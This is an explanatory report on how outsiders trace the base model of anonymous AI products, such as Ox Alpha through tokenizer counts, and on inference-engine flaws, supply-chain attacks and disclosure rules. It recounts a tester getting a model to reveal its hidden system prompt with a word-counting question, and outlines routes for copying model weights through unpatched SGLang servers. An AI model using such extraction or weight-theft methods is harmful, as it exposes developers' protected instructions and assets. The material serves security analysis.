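Testers had better evidence for Ox Alpha, another anonymous model, which appeared on OpenRouter and the coding tool OpenCode on 20 August 2026. In DEJAN's *Ox Alpha is GLM*, a tester asked how many words the previous message contained, and the model revealed its system prompt while counting them. The prompt instructed it to identify itself only as "ox-alpha", from an undisclosed organisation, so testers couldn't simply ask who made it.

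The most useful clue was the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens before the model reads it. Tokenizers from different model families often split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and many services report the number because they charge by the token. Suppose three texts come to 105, 212 and 340 tokens with a known model, and 112, 219 and 347 with an anonymous one. The constant difference of seven suggests that both models use the same tokenizer and that the anonymous service adds seven tokens to every request.

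In *Nobody knows who built AI coding model Ox Alpha*, Riley (2026) describes modelprint, a tool that sends a model nine kinds of test request and compares the results with those of known models. Ox Alpha matched GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on six of the nine, including all four corrected token counts. No other company's closest model matched more than two of the four counts. IBTimes Australia's *Mystery AI Model 'Ox Alpha' Draws Developers With Free Access* cites another analysis, which found 30 matches out of 30 between the tokenizers and an error code, 1214, that Ox Alpha shared with GLM models.

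Thirty matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, but any two models with the same tokenizer would match this way, and another company could have copied the tokenizer of a public GLM model. Modelprint's developer, unclecode, warned that matching fingerprints prove "shared infrastructure, not identity".

Not everyone was convinced:

| Suspected maker | Reported reason |
|---|---|
| Z.ai | Token counts, error messages, similar replies and an earlier anonymous preview |
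| Xiaomi | Earlier anonymous previews |
| Microsoft | Speculation about an unreleased model |
| Google | Vague posts by employees |

One tester thought the token counts pointed to cl100k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer. Riley notes that this would be odd for a Chinese model, but the two readings could both be partly right, because developers can build a new tokenizer from an existing public one. The earlier previews did little to identify the maker, since they fitted both Z.ai and Xiaomi. Z.ai had tested GLM-5 on OpenRouter in February as Pony Alpha. As late as 25 August, Business Today's *What is Ox Alpha?* listed Z.ai and Microsoft as possible makers.

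Z.ai confirmed that week in *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* that it had previewed the model as Ox Alpha, and OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) now names Z.ai as the developer. TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), which uses Z.ai's former name, is dated 27 August, a week after the model appeared.

The testers who suspected Z.ai were right about the family, but they couldn't download the model, GLM-5.3-Flash, until Z.ai published its weights. Until then, the closest match in any collection had to be a different model. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* lists how GLM-5.3-Flash differs from GLM-5.2, another member of the family: it has 320 billion weights instead of 744 billion, and 34 of its 45 attention layers use a design similar to one from Moonshot. Assuming that Ox Alpha had the architecture of GLM-5.2 would therefore have been badly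 wrong.

### Products whose base is no secret

Outsiders don't always need clues, because some companies say which model they started from. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* names Kimi K2.5 as the base. ifeng's *OpenAI亲儿子反水，认中国模型做「赛博义父」* (2026) reports four more models that started from Chinese ones:

| Model | Company or product | Reported base |
|---|---|---|
| Lumen Outpost | Cosine, a British company that maintains old software | Kimi K2.6 |
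| SWE-1.7 | Devin, an AI programmer | Kimi K2.7 |
| Tenet | Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers | Kimi K3 |
| Thomson-1 | Thomson Reuters | A Chinese open model |

The ifeng article appeared in August 2026, soon after Harvey released Tenet. It is a secondary source, so the evidence for Tenet's base is weaker than that for Composer 2's, which rests on statements from both companies. According to ifeng, Tenet was the first model Harvey had trained from open weights, and in early results it completed nearly twice as many tasks as Kimi K3 on Harvey's own legal benchmark. If so, someone who downloaded Kimi K3 would get a model that completes only about half as many of those tasks. ifeng didn't report how many of Kimi K3's weights Harvey changed, so it is unclear how much of Tenet is public.

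Three of the four models in the table come from the Kimi family and none is known to come from Qwen, although Qwen has far more published derivatives than most other families. This doesn't show that products usually use Kimi, because the article is largely about Kimi's success with foreign companies and such examples are to be expected in it.

ifeng also describes a model that could fool someone looking for its base. Thinking Machines, an American company, trained its model Inkling from scratch, but drew on DeepSeek V3 for the architecture and used text generated by Kimi K2.5 to begin the fine-tuning. The architecture might therefore suggest DeepSeek and the style of the answers might suggest Kimi, even though Inkling contains neither model's weights.

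### The cases nobody hears about

These reports can't show how often attempts to trace a model succeed. Correct guesses about famous products make news, especially if the company confirms them, but people rarely publish failed attempts, and attackers who succeed may keep quiet. The reports also leave out products whose developers hide the base model well, and some developers have good reason to hide it. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor kept silent partly because investors valued it as an AI research company and because using a Chinese base model was politically sensitive.

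In *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, Faisal (2026) reports that Anysphere told two US House committees it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models.

Guesses about who made an anonymous preview are easier to check than guesses about most products, because the maker usually wants credit eventually. Zhipu claimed Pony Alpha after five days, and Hunter Alpha and Ox Alpha were each claimed after about a week. Hindustan Times reports that ByteDance, Sea and Alibaba also launched models in 2026 without at first taking credit. A company that sells an adapted model under its own brand may never reveal the base, so a wrong guess about its product could go uncorrected for years.

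The cases also concern identifying a product's base model, and none of the reports describes an outsider obtaining weights that a company wanted to keep private. Kimi K2.5 was already public when Fynn found its name, and Z.ai chose to release GLM-5.3-Flash.

### Names, tokenizers and libraries

None of these identifications began with an open-source library. Fynn found a model's name, and the people who guessed wrong about Hunter Alpha relied on its specifications and self-description.

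After the discovery, Cursor was open about much of its software. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* thanks the teams behind PyTorch, Ray, ThunderKittens and Kimi K2.5. Knowing that Cursor used PyTorch would have ruled out hardly any models. Cursor also tried its training method on a small Qwen model, and a file left over from that experiment might have suggested the wrong base model for its product.

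The Ox Alpha case comes closest to identifying a model through software. Testers relied on its tokenizer, which is a software component, and on an error code that probably came from the system running the model. Both were characteristic of GLM models, so the testers didn't need to know whether Ox Alpha ran on vLLM or SGLang.

A developer can hide a model ID more easily than a tokenizer. Fynn advised Cursor, "At least rename the model ID", which a company can do by using a neutral name in the app and translating it on the server. Replacing a tokenizer is much harder, because the model was trained on one set of tokens and would need more training to use another. A provider could hide the token counts instead, but customers who pay by the token could not then check their bills.

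## How the choice of components changes the risk

Training a model from scratch does the most to keep its weights private, because there is then no public copy to download, but few companies can afford it. The other choices each hide one or two clues to the model's identity, and some create new risks. Keeping the engine up to date usually protects the weights more than hiding which engine a product uses. For example, one flaw published in 2026 could let an attacker copy the weights without knowing which model they belong to.

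### What each choice hides

| Choice | Clue it removes | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house engine instead of a public one | The engine's name, and with it the published flaws | Writing and maintaining the engine alone | Moderate: classifiers need a reference copy, but nobody has tested them on a private engine |
| Libraries built into the program instead of shared ones | The shared copy that Flush+Reload watches | Rebuilding the product for every library update | Strong for Flush+Reload, but Prime+Probe still works |
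| Compiled model file instead of a plain one | The framework's file format and readable layer names | Separate builds for different devices | Strong evidence that it protects little: several tools recover compiled models |
| Own training instead of a public base | The base model | By far the highest of the six | Strong: nobody can download the weights |
| Full fine-tuning instead of an adapter | Exact copies of the base's weights | Memory and computing for training every weight | Strong for the weights, weak for hiding the base's identity |
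| Own servers instead of a host | Traces that the host or its other customers could observe | Hardware, staff and responsibility for security settings | Weak: researchers attacked single laboratory machines, not commercial hosts |

A developer can combine these choices about which components to include with defences that change how the components run, such as adding noise to the answers, running decoy programs and encrypting memory.

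An attacker needs only one good clue, so a safe choice of one component doesn't make up for a leak elsewhere. Compiling a model doesn't hide its base if the base's name appears in the product's network traffic, as it did with Cursor. Cursor also used an outside host, but the name would have been just as visible if the model had run on Cursor's own servers.

Switching a plain model file to the safetensors format takes little work compared with compiling the model, and it removes both a clue to the framework and a security risk. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) compares eight formats for saving models. Some point to a framework. An HDF5 file usually comes from Keras, for example, and PyTorch has its own format. Any framework can use safetensors, which stores the weights without the architecture. It is also the only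 one of the eight that the paper classes as safe, because attackers can hide harmful code in the others. Safetensors doesn't hide the weights, though, and the configuration file that usually accompanies them still names the architecture.

It is hard to say how many developers serve an adapter on top of an unchanged base. For *Understanding Efficient LLM Serving* (2026), Majidi, Morovati and colleagues searched public Python code on GitHub for calls to the functions of inference engines. Of the 1,821 projects that used vLLM, 202 (11%) used functions that the study calls "network pruning". Judging by its detailed listings, these are vLLM's functions for serving adapters. Adapters may be more common than this suggests, since a developer can merge an adapter into the base before loading the model.

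### What an engine's name is worth

An attacker who identifies an engine learns little about the model but can look up the engine's published flaws in the CVE catalogue, which MITRE maintains.

The most serious recent example for model owners is MITRE's *CVE-2026-15978* (2026), which affects all versions of SGLang up to 0.5.15. SGLang can send a model's weights from one machine to another. If the operator has not set an API key (a password for programs), anyone who can reach the server over the network can trigger this transfer and receive all the weights, including the developer's own changes to the base model. The attacker doesn't need to know the architecture or the base model.

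The flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, lower than many others. The score is based on damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and copying the weights affects only confidentiality. For a company whose main asset is its model, the score probably understates the harm.

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, announced this flaw and five others in SGLang on 30 July 2026. No patch was available then, and CERT/CC had been unable to coordinate with the maintainers. It advised operators to keep the service away from untrusted networks. Setting a key does not fully protect a server, because another of the six flaws can reveal its keys in one configuration. *CVE-2026-15978*, an entry in the security company Wiz's database, gives the same range of affected versions. The range may end at 0.5.15 because the next version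 fixed the flaw, or only because 0.5.15 was the latest version when the entry appeared.

Other flaws let an attacker run code on the server. The engine has to be able to read the weights, so an attacker whose code runs with its permissions can normally read them too. The table includes three vLLM flaws from the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), listed under *CVE-2026-27893*, *CVE-2026-41523* and an entry on a leaked memory address. The information on the second SGLang flaw comes from a CERT/CC notice, and its version numbers come from Wiz's *CVE-2026-5760*.

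| Engine and versions | What the attack requires | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| SGLang up to 0.5.15 | Network access to a server without an API key | Copy of all the weights |
| SGLang before 0.5.11 | The operator loads a malicious model | Attacker's code runs |
| vLLM from 0.8.3 to before 0.14.1 | Access to the server's image input, and a second flaw in an image decoder | Attacker's code runs |
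| vLLM from 0.10.1 to before 0.18.0 | The operator loads a malicious model | Attacker's code runs |
| vLLM before 0.22.0 | The operator loads a malicious model and runs Python in its optimised mode | Attacker's code runs |

The third flaw shows how a small leak can help an attacker. Operating systems place programs at random locations in memory so that an attacker has to guess where anything is. An error message from vLLM narrowed about four billion possible locations to about eight. By the measure used earlier for identifying models, the message revealed log2(4,000,000,000/8) ≈ 29 bits, which is more information than it takes to pick out one of three million public models.

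Someone who can only chat with a product can't exploit the flaws that require a malicious model. The attacker has to persuade the developer to download one, which is easier if they know which base model the developer prefers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that attackers could publish an altered version of a popular model with a real or claimed improvement. Developers are used to downloading such versions from strangers.

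The model can also determine which of an engine's flaws apply. vLLM has a setting that stops it from running code supplied with a model. In the fourth flaw, vLLM ignored this setting for two model families, which NVD lists as Nvidia's Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 is the base of Cursor's Composer 2. An attacker who knew only that a product used vLLM couldn't tell whether this flaw affected it.

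### Many products, few engines

Majidi and colleagues give the best available figures on how widely developers use each engine. They excluded projects with little popularity, only one contributor, no activity in the past year or fewer than 100 recorded changes. FlashInfer, which they count as a serving framework, is an attention backend and so is not in this table:

| Engine | Projects using it | Projects in the study's breakdown by technical focus |
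|---|---|---|
| vLLM | 1,821 | 497 |
| SGLang | 54 | 202 |
| LMDeploy | 45 | 33 |
| TensorRT-LLM | 15 | 59 |
| vLLM's share of the total | 94% | 63% |

The two columns are inconsistent because the breakdown contains more SGLang and TensorRT-LLM projects than the totals allow, and the study doesn't explain why. vLLM is clearly ahead in both columns, but its lead may be much smaller than the first suggests.

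Both columns cover only public Python code. A company that runs vLLM as a separate server doesn't have to call it from Python, and most commercial products are not on GitHub. TensorRT-LLM needs Nvidia hardware, which may deter volunteers more than companies. The figures are only a rough guide to what an attacker would find in products.

The more products use the same engine, the less work an attacker does per victim, because preparing an attack on the engine takes the same effort whether ten products use it or ten thousand. Fingerprinting also takes less work per product, because one set of reference systems serves for every product with the same engine and model.

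If all engines are equally likely to have a serious flaw, concentrating products on one engine doesn't change the expected number of vulnerable products, but it makes it more likely that all of them are vulnerable at once. Suppose there are 1,000 products, and each engine has a 20% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. If all the products use one engine, there is a 20% chance that all 1,000 are vulnerable and an 80% chance that none are, so the expected number is 200. If they are spread evenly over ten engines with independent flaws, the expected number is still 200, but the chance that every product is vulnerable in the same year is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

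Real engines can share code, and flaws along with it. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find Serious AI Bugs* (2025) reports flaws with the same cause in engines from Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, and in vLLM and SGLang. The engines unpacked messages in an unsafe way that could run any code hidden in them. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* found that developers had copied files from one project to another, sometimes line for line, and had copied the flaw with them. A company that chose a less popular engine to be different might therefore have had the same flaw. An in-house engine could also inherit a flaw this way if its developers borrow public code.

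The example also assumes that popular and obscure engines are equally likely to have a flaw. A popular engine attracts more attackers, but also more people looking for flaws to fix, and one fix serves every product that installs it. The 2026 record fits this. The NVD entries for all three vLLM flaws list a version that fixes them. CERT/CC published four notices on SGLang between April and July, covering 11 flaws. Two of them, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) and CERT/CC's *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026), report no patch and no response from the maintainers. But two projects are too few to show that popularity was the reason, and the notices describe only the situation on the day they were published.

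A fix also helps only after it reaches the product. Red Hat sells packaged software that includes vLLM, and NVD lists five Red Hat products as affected by the memory leak. The entry dates from 2 February 2026, but NVD added links to some of Red Hat's security updates only on 29 June. Some of Red Hat's customers may therefore have waited months longer than people who installed vLLM directly. Some fixes are also incomplete. The flaw affecting Kimi K2.5 remained after vLLM's developers had fixed two similar ones.

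### Attacks through dependencies

An engine or framework relies on many smaller packages, called dependencies, which have dependencies of their own. *Supply-Chain Attacks in Machine Learning Frameworks* (Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz) reports 305 dependencies for Hugging Face's Transformers library and 14 for Requests, a popular package for fetching web pages. An attacker who takes over any of the 305 can get code into products that use Transformers.

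Python offers little protection once a program has loaded a package. The package can read and change the variables of the main program and of every other package in it. It could copy the weights from memory without exploiting any flaw in the engine.

Gao and colleagues were more interested in attacks that are harder to notice. A company may notice a package that opens files or contacts an unknown server, but is less likely to notice one that changes a number inside a model's defences. In their scenario, the attacker knows which framework and dependencies the product uses, and contributes harmless-looking code to a dependency that makes the model easier to fool or copy. A component list would be useful for this attack.

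The greater risk does not appear to make AI developers more careful. In one study, discussions in the 50 most popular machine learning projects on GitHub showed a similar level of attention to supply-chain security to those in 50 other popular projects. Among the AI projects, security received less attention in frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow than in the applications built on them.

In March 2026, attackers compromised LiteLLM, a package that gives programs access to hundreds of language models through one interface. Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, relayed a warning that two new versions contained code to steal passwords and install a backdoor. The attackers had apparently got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used to check their software. According to NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise*, the malicious versions appeared at 10:39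 UTC on 24 March, and the package index PyPI quarantined them at 13:38.

The attackers did not need to know which products used LiteLLM, because every system that installed one of the new versions in those three hours ran their code. A stolen password for a company's storage could then give them the weights. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* quotes LiteLLM's developers as saying that customers who used the official Docker image (a ready-made package of the program) were safe, because its dependencies were pinned to fixed versions. Pinning blocks repairs as well as malicious updates, so a developer who pins versions has to watch for new flaws and change the versions by hand.

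A dependency can also be risky even if no attacker has taken it over. Unit 42 found similar flaws in three libraries, one from Nvidia, one from Salesforce, and one released jointly by Apple and a Swiss university. All three used Hydra, a tool from Meta, to read the settings stored with a model, and an attacker could put code in those settings. Two of the libraries were vulnerable even though they worked only with safetensors, a safe format for weights. The flaw in Nvidia's library had existed since at least 2020. All three developers had released fixes by the time Unit 42 published its findings, and Unit 42 had found no malicious use by December 2025. But it also counted just over 100 libraries that support models on Hugging Face, and almost 50 of them use Hydra.

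### The dispute over component lists

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a formal list of the components in a product. The minimum contents that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published in 2021 include each component's name, version and supplier, and which other component it belongs to. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover AI models as well as software, and a list that includes AI models is often called an AI-BOM. CycloneDX has a field for a component's ancestors, which can hold the name of a base model.

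Some software companies object that such a list shows attackers what to target. The NTIA replied in *SBOM Myths vs. Facts* (2021) that attackers have other ways to identify components and often don't need to. It added that customers can't protect themselves against a flaw in software they don't know they have.

In laboratory fingerprinting experiments, about ten prompts were enough to identify an engine, so leaving the engine off a list would not hide it for long. But the failed attempt to tell CUDA versions apart suggests that the version is harder to find. A list gives the exact version, so an attacker can see at once which published flaws apply.

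The list is more useful to an attacker who wants one company's model, because a failed attempt might alert the company. An attacker looking for any vulnerable server can simply try the attack on every server, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rates the SGLang weight flaw as one that attackers can automate.

The LiteLLM case strongly supports the customers' side. A company with an up-to-date list could search it for versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 and know within minutes whether it had a problem, while other companies had to search every machine or ask each supplier and wait. The list would not have prevented the attack. It would probably not have mentioned Trivy either, because LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check the package but did not make it part of the package.

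If a list reveals that a product's model descends from Kimi or Llama, that information stays useful to an attacker for as long as the product uses the model. An outdated version of vLLM is useful to know about only until the developer updates the engine. But customers also have good reasons to want to know the base model, for instance if someone finds a backdoor in it or if its licence restricts how they may use the product.

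### Licences and disclosure law

Developers can't keep every component secret, because some licences and laws require disclosure. They differ in who gets the information:

| Rule | What the developer must provide | Who receives it | From when |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT and Apache 2.0 licences | Licence text and copyright notices | Anyone who receives a copy of the software | Distribution |
| Llama 3.1 licence | The words "Built with Llama" | The public | Release of the product |
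| Kimi K2.5 licence, for large commercial products | The name "Kimi K2.5" in the user interface | Users | Once the product passes the size limit |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: reports | Warning of flaws that attackers are exploiting | National response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 11 September 2026 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act: component list | At least the product's direct dependencies | Authorities, on request | 11 December 2027 |
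| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Architecture and number of weights, among other things | Companies that build on the model, and the EU's AI Office on request | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: public summary | Summary of the training data | The public | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Use of other companies' trained models and any changes to them | Authorities | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |

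Many phone apps have a page of open-source licences to provide the notices in the first row. An attacker can learn from this page which framework to look for, without analysing the program. A company that runs the same libraries only on its own servers doesn't distribute them, so these licences don't require it to publish anything.

Model licences can apply more broadly. The Llama 3.1 licence covers online services as well as downloads, and requires anyone who distributes a model trained from Llama to start the model's name with "Llama". Kimi K2.5's rule applies to products with more than 100 million monthly users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. A company can negotiate other terms, as Cursor may have done through its commercial partnership.

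The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, requires manufacturers to list a product's components but not to publish the list or give it to customers. This helps keep the list from attackers but does little for a customer who wants to know whether a product uses LiteLLM. Manufacturers may also leave out dependencies of dependencies, which make up most of the 305 packages that Gao and colleagues counted for Transformers. Services that customers use only through a website mostly fall outside the law.

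The AI Act comes closer to revealing a product's base model. Under the European Commission's template for the public summary, a company that has modified someone else's general-purpose model has to name that model. But under guidelines from July 2025, the company normally counts as the provider of a new model, and so has this duty, only if its changes took more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Composer 2's additional training took about three times as much computing as training its base, or nine times this threshold, so the duty would probably apply if Cursor offers the model in the EU. Training an adapter usually takes far less than a third, so companies whose products share the most weights with a public model are the least likely to be legally required to name it.

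The makers of open models don't have to prepare the documentation for authorities and other companies if they already publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. This exemption doesn't apply to the most capable models, which the law treats as a systemic risk.

### What secrecy can achieve

Security engineers have long held that a system should stay safe even if an enemy knows how it works. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, made this argument about military ciphers in 1883. The US standards agency NIST likewise advises that a server's security should not depend on keeping its components secret. After a leak, a company can replace a password more easily than a design that thousands of people have seen.

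Keeping a popular component secret gives little protection, as the figures on engines show. Suppose an attacker has prepared an attack for each of the four engines and tries them in order of popularity. If products used engines in the same proportions as the first column of Majidi and colleagues' figures, the attacker would need an average of 1.1 attempts to find the right one, or 1.5 with the proportions in the second column. An attacker who knew the engine in advance would need only one. The saving is small, although an attacker who has to avoid detection might value it.

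Hiding which components a product uses gives more protection when they are unusual. An attacker would try TensorRT-LLM last or next to last, and would have no attack ready for a private engine. But this protection ends if any employee, supplier or error message reveals the component.

It is still sensible to remove details that no customer needs, such as version numbers in error messages and the base model's name in network traffic. This takes almost no effort, but a developer who relies on it may postpone more important work. A server with an outdated version of SGLang and no API key is unsafe whether or not anyone has published its component list, and removing the engine's name from its replies would not stop an automated attack.

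A reasonable compromise is to give customers and authorities the full software list in confidence, and to plan as if attackers will eventually see it. If a leak would force a company to change something urgently, such as an old software version or an open port, the company should make that change anyway. The base model is harder to deal with because the company can't replace it quickly. If a product's value depends on keeping its base model secret, the only lasting protection is to add enough of the company's own training or data that a rival who downloads the base model still lacks what customers pay for.
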